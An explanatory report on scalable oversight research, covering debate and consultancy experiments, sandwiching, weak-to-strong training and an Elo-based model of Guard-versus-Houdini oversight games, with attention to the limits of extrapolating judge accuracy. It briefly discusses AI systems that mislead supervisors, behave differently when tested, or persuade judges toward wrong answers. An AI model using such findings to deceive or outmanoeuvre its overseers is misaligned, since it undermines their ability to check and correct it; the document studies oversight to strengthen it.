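# Projecting AI oversight performance beyond the capability gaps that have been tested

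## What oversight experiments measure and where they stop

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the supervised task. It matters because developers steer today's models largely through feedback. People or other models mark outputs as good or bad, and training reinforces the ones marked good. This works only as long as whoever gives the feedback can tell good outputs from bad ones.

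Researchers study oversight using existing models. They have a weaker overseer check a stronger system, record how often the overseer is right, and repeat this with other pairs. Some then fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict how well oversight would work on systems stronger than any they tested. These predictions have much less evidence behind them than the fitted curve does within the tested range.

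### A weak judge and a strong model

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how well a weaker language model can judge a stronger one's work. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark in which the solver must work out a rule and apply it to produce a grid. For each problem, the stronger model wrote a solution. The weaker model read the problem, the solution and any arguments the experimenters let it see, then judged whether the solution was correct. The experimenters checked this verdict by running the program on test cases or comparing the grid with a hidden target.

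The weaker model here is the *overseer*, a person or model that judges, monitors or supervises another system. The stronger model is the *overseen system*. This overseer is also a *judge* because it only has to decide whether an answer is correct; other overseers have other jobs, such as scanning code for sabotage. The test cases and hidden grids supply the *ground truth*, the correct answer that the experimenters know independently of the overseer and need in order to score its verdicts.

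If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that answers "correct" every time has an accuracy of 70% but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. A judge that always answers "correct" gets 0.82 on the first and zero on the second, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

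The experiment covers five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues also had every model solve the problems alone so they could measure how mismatched each pair is.

| Task | Overseen system | Judge | Overseen system's solo solve rate | Judge's solo solve rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
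| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |

The protocol determines what the judge reads besides the answer. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once a rival points it out, even one the judge would never have found unaided. In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer and nobody contradicts it. Both protocols give the judge a capable advocate, but only debate includes an opponent, so a difference in their results indicates what the opponent adds.

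Studies use "consultancy" and "debate" for somewhat different procedures. In the main version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant argue for the right and wrong answers equally often. They meant this to imitate a worst case in which human feedback cannot separate right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend the answer it had produced, and in their form of debate the second speaker is a critic that may agree with the first. Debate can more easily outperform a consultant that has to argue for a falsehood half the time, so a gain "over consultancy" does not mean the same thing in both studies.

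### From sandwiched people to pairs of models

The set-up comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, called *sandwiching*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research programme. At the time, no available system broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers could not practise overseeing one. But some systems already exceeded some people. The experimenters therefore pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts, and ask the ordinary participants to get reliable work out of the model.

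Bowman and colleagues take an example from Cotra about medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken material. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice. They may use any technique on the model, but they can't consult a clinician or a medical text. Only when they are convinced that they have succeeded do experts grade the outcome, ideally against what the experts could have got from the same model under their own supervision. The non-experts then try again with a better technique. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without grading afterwards, because nobody could grade a system more capable than every expert.

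The pairs in the table above come from changing this design in two ways. Bowman and colleagues made one change: they gave participants multiple-choice questions with known answers, so experts weren't needed at the end. As they note, this means the experiment doesn't show how well an expert could have made the model perform. Kenton and colleagues also used questions with known answers, but replaced the non-expert humans with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster to use. They could then set the capability gap by choosing the judge. Weak models may not make the same mistakes as people, so some researchers still run human judges alongside model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both to judge debates about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know. They supplied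 the ground truth by writing a true and a false statement for each of 100 subtopics.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the older form. The non-expert is a user who knows what software they want but cannot fully specify or check it, and an expert evaluator scores how closely the model's requirements document matches the user's intent.

*Weak-to-strong training* starts from the same imbalance but does without an argument or a verdict. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first train a small model on correct answers and have it label fresh examples, mistakes included. Then they train a strong model on those labels. Finally they train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find out how well it can do under ideal teaching. If the three resulting scores are *W* for the weak model, *S* for the strong model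 that learned from it, and *C* for the ceiling, the outcome of interest is the share of the gap that weak supervision recovers:

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Here the overseer supplies a training signal and the experimenters measure how well the stronger model performs after training on it, whereas in debate and consultancy they measure the overseer's own verdicts.

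### Inside and outside the measured range

Suppose a team tests judges overseeing AI systems at four capability gaps, with two possible answers to every question, and finds the accuracies in the second column below. All the numbers are invented. The team fits a straight line, *A* = 90 − 0.06*g*, and a curve that flattens towards the 50% expected from random guessing, *A* = 50 + 40*e*^(−*g*/500), where *A* is the accuracy in percent and *g* is the gap.

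| Gap | Measured accuracy | Straight line | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| 150 | none | 81% | 80% |
| 200 | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| 300 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 600 | none | 54% | 62% |
| 800 | none | 42% | 58% |

Estimating accuracy at a gap of 150 is *interpolation*, because there are measurements on both sides, and the two curves agree there to within about a point. Estimating it at 800 is *extrapolation*, and there the curves are 16 points apart. The data can't show which curve is better, because with 300 questions at each gap, chance alone moves a measured accuracy by two or three points, more than the curves differ anywhere between 0 and 300. The curves differ at 800 because of an assumption made before fitting. The flattening curve is based on the assumption that a judge never does worse than guessing, while the straight line allows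 accuracy to fall below chance, as could happen if a persuasive system talks the judge out of correct answers. A third curve might follow the line exactly up to 300 and then drop sharply, and no amount of testing below 300 would reveal the drop.

The *measured range* is the set of conditions under which experiments have produced results with known ground truth. A value taken from a fitted curve outside that range is a *projection*, even if it looks precise.

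The table has only one axis, so it doesn't separate the capability gap from the capability level. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the overseen system is than the overseer on some stated scale, and the *capability level* is where the pair stands on that scale. Two of the coding pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested have almost the same gap in solo solve rate, 8.5 points for the Qwen3.5 pair and 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair, but the gpt-oss judge solves 59.0% of the problems and the Qwen3.5 judge 65.2%. A curve over the gap alone treats these as practically the same case. They may be, but researchers need both the gap and the level to test that. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, get both by placing the overseer and the overseen system on a single scale of general ability, using the Elo rating system from chess.

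A projection can be an extrapolation even when the capability gap is within the tested range. If experiments have covered gaps of up to 300 points among today's models, a projection for a 200-point gap between two future systems would still be an extrapolation, because nobody has measured anything at those systems' capability level.

### Why the measurements end

The most obvious limit of oversight experiments is that they cannot test systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can make the capability gap very large by choosing a weak overseer. Burns and colleagues used models spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training, and had supervisors at the level of GPT-2 teach GPT-4. But the strongest model they tested was still GPT-4. Each new model extends the range that researchers can test and lets them check some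 old projections, but projections about later models remain untested. Those later models may not resemble their predecessors. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody knows how superhuman models will be built, and that such models could generalise from their training in ways that differ in kind from today's.

Ground truth also becomes unavailable at some point, and building a stronger model does not restore it. Burns and colleagues argue that if a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of intricate code, people will not be able to tell reliably whether the code follows their intentions or is safe to run. The ceiling *C* in their formula could not then be measured, because nobody would have the correct answers needed to train the model that sets it. Sandwiching has a similar limit, since the experts who grade the results set an upper bound on the quality of supervision.

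This limit does not apply to tasks that can be checked mechanically. A hidden grid or a thorough set of test cases checks a superhuman solver as well as a mediocre one. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic for that reason, and they leave open whether their findings carry over to creative writing or the design of scientific experiments. But tasks with a mechanical check are also the ones that least need an overseer, so experiments limited to them cover a biased sample of the places where people would want to rely on oversight. Mechanical checks also have faults. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, the transcripts revealed cases in which the tests did not match the written task.

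Even a score from inside the measured range may not describe how a capable system behaves in use, because the system may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. When Bowman and colleagues set out the problem, they had in mind models that intentionally mislead their supervisors. Current experiments mostly obtain adversarial behaviour by asking for it. Engels and colleagues, for example, prompt a model to deceive and list this among the limitations of their work, since a model that deceives on request may be a poor guide to one that has its own reasons to deceive.

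Anyone who wants to use a fitted curve beyond its data therefore needs to explain what justifies extending it, what could make the extension fail, and how anyone would detect the failure at gaps and levels where there is no ground truth to show that the overseer was wrong.

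## The capability gap and how judges perform as it grows

Plotting a curve over the capability gap requires measuring the gap, and researchers do this in several ways. Some hide a document from the judge and let the AI systems read it. Some test each model alone on the same questions and subtract the scores. Others look up both models on a public leaderboard. In weak-to-strong training, most compare the models' sizes.

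| Measure | What counts as the gap | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | The overseen system reads a text that the judge cannot see | Present or absent |
| Solo solve rate | The difference between the shares of test problems that each solves alone | Percentage points on that test |
| Benchmark rank | Each model's position on a public leaderboard | An order |
| Model size | The ratio of the models' parameters or pretraining compute | A ratio that may not follow ability |

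Two models can be far apart on one of these measures and level on another, so whether judges get worse as the gap grows depends partly on which measure the experimenters used.

### Hiding the text from the judge

Experimenters have the most control over a gap that they create themselves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, or some 5,000 words. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers. The judge could not read the story and had to decide from their arguments and from quotations that a tool had checked against the text. When GPT-4-Turbo judged a debate between copies of itself, access to the story was the only difference between the judge and the debaters.

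Language-model judges that saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 48% of the time, and people did so 60% of the time. Consultancy raised these figures to 54% and 78%, and debate raised them to 76% and 88%. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that read the story scored 92.5%. Using the formula for the recovered share of the gap in weak-to-strong training, debate closed a little over 60% of the distance between the uninformed and informed model judges. For people, it closed 70% if those who read the story make no mistakes, and more if they make some.

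A text is either hidden or visible, so this gap has no curve. What Khan and colleagues varied was the debaters' skill at persuasion. They had a model write several versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive one. They then rated the resulting debaters with the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

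Debaters with equal ratings each win 50% of the time, and a debater rated 400 points above its opponent wins 91% of the time. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, so the ratings can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct. Across 20 debaters, greater persuasiveness helped more when defending the correct answer than when defending the wrong one, and the judge became more accurate. With consultants, the same kind of optimisation helped the wrong answers more, and the judge became less accurate. The overseen system improved in the same way in both cases, so a claim that oversight gets harder as AI systems get stronger is incomplete without the protocol.

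Khan and colleagues fitted their line for consultancy with one extra point that nobody measured, 50% accuracy at a win rate of 100%. By design, each consultant argues for the right and wrong answers equally often, so one that always wins makes the judge right exactly half the time. Accuracy at a 100% win rate is therefore known in advance, which is unusual for an oversight curve, but the shape of the curve up to that point still has to be measured.

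Kenton and colleagues objected that future AI systems will differ from their overseers in reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as in access to documents. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 128 questions from each of nine tasks in front of four judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. One set of very difficult science questions appears in two forms, one where only the debaters can read an article that explains the answer, and one with no article, where the judge has the same information as the debaters.

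Debate beat consultancy on every task. A judge that answers alone is a harder baseline than a consultant who argues for a false answer half the time, and debate's results against it were mixed. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate was better than having the judge answer without the article, but no better than letting the judge read it. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none, and the advantage appeared only when the judge was "not too weak". This suggests that debate helped on the hidden-article tasks largely by passing information to the judge, and that it helped less when the judge had all the information but reasoned less well.

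Consultancy also has a problem that an average doesn't show. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debate version, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted correct choices a little less often but rejected many more of the wrong ones.

### Model size in weak-to-strong training

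In weak-to-strong training, the gap is usually measured as a ratio of model sizes. Burns and colleagues plotted the student's test accuracy against its pretraining compute, with a separate curve for each size of supervisor. They could widen the gap with either a larger student or a smaller supervisor, which let them separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the capability level.

Later studies have found that students recover a smaller share of the gap as it widens. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), one vision model learned from a series of weaker supervisors. The student recovered much of the gap when the supervisor's score was close to 0.74, the student's ceiling, and a steadily smaller share as the supervisors got worse.

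A student can gain more over its teacher even as the share of the gap it recovers falls. Suppose the ceiling is 0.74 (all scores here are invented). If a teacher at 0.70 produces a student at 0.73, the student has recovered 75% of the gap but beats its teacher by only 0.03. If a teacher at 0.50 produces a student at 0.60, the student has recovered only 42% of the gap but beats its teacher by 0.10. The student's final score matters most for judging whether the stronger model will be safe to use. That score is lower in the second case, and neither the share nor the gain over the teacher gives it directly.

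The size of both models matters as well as the gap between them. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which covers training on preference signals, a student with 7 billion parameters improved much more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. But a 7-billion student under a 3-billion supervisor also improved more than a 3-billion student under a 1.5-billion supervisor. The size ratios in these two cases are close, 2.3 and 2, so most of the difference probably comes from the larger size of the first pair. This evidence covers only a handful of models and one training method, but a curve based on the ratio alone would have predicted nearly the same improvement in both cases.

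Size can also misidentify the weaker party. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after learning from a teacher with 70%. The small teacher has already trained on the task, so it starts out better at it than the large student. The paper attributes the student's gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models have different knowledge and the trained student ends up with some of both. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) similarly finds, in theory, that the student's gain scales with how much it disagrees with its teacher. Two teacher-student pairs with the same size ratio may disagree by very different amounts.

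The result also changes with the training method. Burns and colleagues improved their students' performance on most language tasks by adding a term to the training objective. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this term as comparing the student's prediction with the same prediction rounded to a yes or no, which reinforces the student's confidence in its own view. Both models, and so the gap between them, stayed the same, so a curve fitted to the original method's results would have mispredicted the new method's.

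### Five pairs with known solve rates

The judges in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues see the whole problem and solution, so no information is hidden from them. The critic in the debates is a second copy of the stronger model. The table orders the five pairs by the difference in solo solve rates.

| Overseen system and judge | Solve-rate gap, in points | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | 95% interval |
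|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 8.5 | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 8.7 | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 13.2 | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 31.7 | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 50.0 | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |

Debate produced a clear gain for three pairs and no significant gain for the other two. Two pairs had almost identical gaps, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only one of them showed a clear gain. A straight line fitted to all five points slopes upwards by about a quarter of a point of macro-F1 for each point of gap in solve rate. It predicts a gain of about 5.6 points for each of those two pairs, but they gained 14.0 and 1.4.

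Even the upward slope comes from pooling the two tasks. Within both the three coding pairs and the two logic pairs, the gain from debate is smallest where the capability gap is largest. Debate therefore appears to help more as the gap grows when the tasks are pooled, and less when each task is fitted separately, but five pairs are too few to support either conclusion.

The null results are reasonably firm, because the two coding experiments that found no gain were large enough to detect an improvement of about 3 points in the gpt-oss pair and 5 in the smaller Qwen pair. Debate may have helped a little in those experiments, but not by anything close to 14 points.

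Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts that endorsed a wrong solution fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for the Gemini pair, from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Opus pair and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair. When verdicts serve as training rewards, this kind of error matters most, because approving a mistake rewards the model for making it. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the coding tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the gain.

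### What separated the pairs that gained

Elasky and colleagues made a more specific comparison of how well the critic sorts correct solutions from wrong ones and how well the judge does so when it sees only the solution, without any arguments. The critic was better in the three pairs that gained. Its lead in macro-F1, calculated from the published error rates, was about 19 points for the larger Qwen pair, 16 for Gemini and 12 for Opus. In the smaller Qwen pair the lead was 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pair the critic was worse than the judge.

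A better critic is useless to a judge that doesn't check what the critic says. To measure checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and record whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the code or testing a rule against the examples. These are the rates among correct verdicts:

| Judge | Checked under consultancy | Checked under debate |
|---|---|---|
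| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

Two of the transcripts illustrate the difference. In one problem, the program has to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposed code rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. The critic pointed out that a tree of *n* nodes always has a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The Qwen3.5-35B judge rederived this bound, built a test case that neither debater had tried, and correctly rejected the code. Without the critic, the same judge had approved the code after running the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case.

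In the other, the code failed when the input was zero, and the critic said so. The gpt-oss-20B judge responded with a table of checks in which the code handled zero as a special case, which it does not do. The judge dismissed the critic and approved the solution with a stated confidence of 0.99.

This explanation fits all five pairs, but there are only five, and the critic's lead and the judge's checking go together in all of them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a judge that checks carefully would gain anything from a mediocre critic, or whether a careless judge could benefit from an excellent one. Elasky and colleagues add that their pairs don't cleanly separate the critic's lead from broader differences in capability, because the logic puzzles are much harder than the coding problems. The checking rates also depend on a single model's reading of the transcripts, which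 no human reviewers confirmed, although a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be explained by that model's quirks.

The critic's lead is also less useful for forecasting than it looks. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's final macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. When a judge ends up about as accurate as its critic, its gain over judging alone must be about as large as the critic's lead. Measuring the lead therefore explains why debate worked on a given pair, but it doesn't predict how large the lead will be in the next generation of models. The solve-rate gap didn't predict the lead even among these five pairs.

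Elasky and colleagues also ran a small experiment that isolates the capability gap better than the five pairs do. They kept the larger Qwen pair's solutions and arguments as they were and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, mostly because the judge's score under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Its score under debate barely moved, from 0.833 to 0.837. With the original judge, simplifying the judge's instructions also raised the consultancy score, to 0.774, and cut the gain to 7.3 points.

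The curves for debate's advantage and the judge's accuracy can therefore have different shapes. In this experiment, accuracy under debate stayed flat as the gap grew, but debate's advantage increased because the weaker judge did worse without a critic. A developer who wants to know how far to trust a judge needs the accuracy curve.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of each debate and chose model judges that rank below it on public leaderboards. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and mirror life. Each judge chose between the true and the false statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

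The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the main debate condition, 92 people each read one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Consultancy didn't help the 80 people who questioned a single advocate. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

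The 16-point rise is encouraging, but part of it probably reflects an unlucky starting point, since this group began well below chance. Participants in two other conditions also read a debate before discussing it, and across all three groups (324 people) accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The group that gained 16 points had 92 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6% is uncertain by about ten points either way, and it isn't clear that the group ended up better than chance. People changed their minds in the right direction much more often than in the wrong one, but they did not become reliable judges.

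The language models had no consistent response to debate. The table gives their accuracy when the experimenters did not plant any belief beforehand.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
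| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Gain |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Loss |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Gain |

Debate helped people, but someone extrapolating from the six models alone would have predicted the opposite. The weakest model lost 25 points after reading the debates, and the two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also lost accuracy, though not significantly. People know less about these topics than any of the models, so extending the models' trend to them suggests that debate would harm them too.

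Some of the contrast comes from the judges' starting accuracy. A judge at 41% on a question with two possible answers is already below chance and mostly has room to improve, while a judge at 72% can lose a lot of accuracy. After the debates, Gemma and the human participants were only ten points apart, and all the larger models were still well ahead of the humans. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew most of the facts from their training data, so a debate could add little. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, no judge could know the story beforehand, and model judges became much more accurate.

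A fairer comparison uses the models that Carro and colleagues instructed to hold a general belief, true for half of them and false for the rest, so that they started near 50% as people did. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, about as much as the pooled human participants. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas people with a false belief had improved by 24 points. But a model that keeps a belief from its instructions may just be following them, and it's hard to know whether this resembles a person's reluctance to change their mind.

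A curve fitted to model judges is a poor forecast for human judges, and it isn't obvious how to correct it. In the story experiment, people beat model judges by 12 points under debate and by 24 under consultancy, so a single correction wouldn't fit even that one study. In the science debates, the larger models outperformed people, so the correction would have to change sign. At a minimum, forecasting human oversight would require results from human judges at several capability gaps. Carro and colleagues tested human judges against only one debater model, which gives a single gap.

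Other evidence on people suggests that the protocol matters at least as much as the gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer is usually in a consultancy, since nobody is arguing the other side. It cites 2023 work by Michael and colleagues, in which many of human judges' errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, a language model persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Few people were, since only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

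The same study found that the truth had a smaller advantage when a language model did the persuading than when a person did, and it raises the possibility that this advantage will shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that it did shrink with consultants and a model judge. In debate, they found that the truth's advantage grew, but this may not carry over to people who face a single persuasive assistant.

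### Judges that the measures misplace

A judge can be weaker overall than the model it oversees and still be better at checking solutions. The judge gpt-oss-20B has a solve rate 8.7 points below that of the model it oversees, but it is slightly better at deciding whether a finished solution is correct than the larger model is as critic. The gap in checking ability is therefore zero or negative. Debate didn't help here, but that doesn't mean gpt-oss-20B is a bad judge. Its macro-F1 under consultancy was 0.777, compared with 0.692 for the Qwen3.5-35B judge that gained 14 points from debate, though the two judged different solutions.

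This is possible because checking is often easier than solving. Elasky and colleagues found that in all five pairs, the stronger model was better at verifying solutions (76% to 91% accuracy) than at producing them (60% to 74% solved). But the size of this advantage didn't predict which pairs would gain from debate, and the two pairs that gained nothing also had it.

A related problem is that models' abilities are uneven, so a judge's solve rate on puzzles can be a poor guide to how well it follows someone else's reasoning about them. Gemini 3 Flash solves 12.5% of the logic puzzles and Opus 4.5 solves 28.8%, but after a debate Gemini 3 Flash gave the wrong verdict on 8.3% of solutions and Opus 4.5 on 19.3%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate partly because it had a better critic.

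The overseen system's abilities are just as uneven. Carro and colleagues did not report how accurately their debater answers the questions, because a debater assigned the false statement needs a different skill, which is to argue consistently against what it knows and build a plausible case. A system could get much better at this while its benchmark scores hardly change. The gap that matters to the judge would then widen, but the curve's axis would not show it.

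People are the hardest to place on a capability scale. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which asks people which of two answers they prefer, rate only models. Carro and colleagues assume that the gap is largest for their human judges, which is reasonable for specialised science. A solve rate can put people and models on one scale, but only for one task at a time, and the order changes from task to task. Before reading anything, people did much worse than the models on the science statements (48.5% on average, against 79.6% for models with no planted belief). On the story questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers did better than the models (60% against 48%). So the gap between people and a model depends on the task, even for the same people and the same model.

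### Which results form a trend

A trend across capability gaps requires results for at least three gaps measured on the same scale, with the task, the protocol and preferably one of the two parties held constant. Few of these experiments meet that standard.

Weak-to-strong experiments provide some evidence of how performance changes as the capability gap grows. The vision experiment in *Co-Supervised Learning* uses one student with a series of supervisors, and the share of the performance gap recovered falls as the capability gap widens. Burns and colleagues tested a grid of students and supervisors. These experiments show how well a model learns from a weaker one, but they don't directly measure how well a weaker model judges a stronger one's answers.

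Khan and colleagues provide the best series of results on judges, testing many debaters and consultants with the same judge on the same kind of question. The judge's accuracy rose with persuasiveness under debate and fell with it under consultancy. Persuasiveness here means skill at persuading that judge about stories the judge cannot see, which may or may not follow general ability. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters also made judges more accurate across a wider range of tasks, but the effect was more modest. They also tested four judges with the same debaters, which gives a second series, but those judges come from different model families and are ranked without measured distances between them.

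The other results are separate points. The five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested differ in model family, task and judge, as well as in the gap. When they replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair, they changed nothing else, but that comparison gives only two points, which can't determine the shape of a curve. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues can be ranked only approximately, and they have no common scale that includes people.

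Carro and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues saw debate reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. They suggest that debate works best at an intermediate gap, too large for the judge to manage alone but small enough for it to follow the arguments. If so, the benefit of debate rises with the gap and then falls, and a curve fitted to the rising side would overestimate the benefit at the larger gaps that the projection is meant to cover. The human judges tested by Carro and colleagues don't easily fit this pattern, since they had the largest presumed gap and still gained. Neither do the five pairs from Elasky and colleagues, where the pair with the middle gap gained nothing. Testing the idea would require one set of debaters and a single family of judges, with enough judge sizes to locate a peak.

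## The Elo model of oversight games

Engels and colleagues come closest to producing such a series. They had 14 language models play four games that imitate oversight, with each model playing both overseer and adversary, and placed all the models on one scale of general ability. They built a rule to predict how well any model on that scale would oversee any other, including models that don't exist yet. The rule uses a curve to turn each model's general ability into a game rating, then a formula to turn two ratings into a win probability.

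### From win rates to ratings

The overseer in these games is the *Guard*, and the overseen adversary is the *Houdini*, after the escape artist. Every match ends with a win for one of them. For each game, Engels and colleagues make a table with a row for each model as Guard and a column for each model as Houdini. The entry *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of matches in which Guard *i* beat Houdini *j*. Fourteen models make 196 pairings, including each model against itself.

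Each model then gets two ratings per game, called *domain Elos*. One is for its skill as Guard and the other for its skill as Houdini, because a model may be better at spotting lies than at telling them. The formula that Khan and colleagues used for their debaters converts the difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's into a win rate. Its base of 10 and divisor of 400 are chess conventions, and adding 100 points to every rating does not change the win rates.

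In an invented example, Guard A beats Houdini 1 in 64% of games and Houdini 2 in 50%, while Guard B beats Houdini 1 in 50% and has never played Houdini 2. Ratings of 100 for Guard A and Houdini 2, and 0 for Guard B and Houdini 1, reproduce all three results and predict that Guard B will beat Houdini 2 in 36% of games. With real data no set of ratings fits perfectly, so an optimiser looks for the 28 ratings that come closest to reproducing the 196 observed win rates.

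### From general ability to skill at a game

Ratings fitted this way cover only models that have played the game. To predict the rating of a model that hasn't, Engels and colleagues relate skill at the game to *general Elo*, the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which is known beforehand.

They expect the link between general ability and skill at a game to have three phases. Below some level of general ability, a player cannot play at all, and getting slightly smarter doesn't help. A toddler, for example, never wins at chess. Above that level, more ability brings more skill. They model this middle phase as a straight line, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Eventually the player reaches the best possible play and further ability adds nothing, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

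The resulting curve is flat, then rises, then is flat again. They call it the *Double ReLU*, because it is the difference between two copies of a function, ReLU, that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α · [ReLU(*g* − *g*₁) − ReLU(*g* − *g*₂)]

Here *g* is general Elo, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the points where the rise starts and stops, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the domain Elos on the lower and upper plateaus. The slope α equals (*E*₂ − *E*₁)/(*g*₂ − *g*₁), so four numbers determine the curve. If the plateaus are at 900 and 1200 and the rise runs from a general Elo of 1150 to 1300, α is 2. A model with a general Elo of 1200 then has a domain Elo of 1000, and every model above 1300 has a domain Elo of 1200.

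The 14 models may not show all three phases in a given game. Engels and colleagues therefore compare four candidate fits, from a plain straight line to the full Double ReLU, and choose among them with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

*k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. The curve with the lowest value is selected. With 14 data points and normally distributed errors, one extra parameter lowers the value only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than about 13%, and two only if they cut it by more than about 25%. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking noise for bends in the curve, but it can't detect a plateau that starts above the strongest model. For their projections, Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines and assume that no plateau begins.

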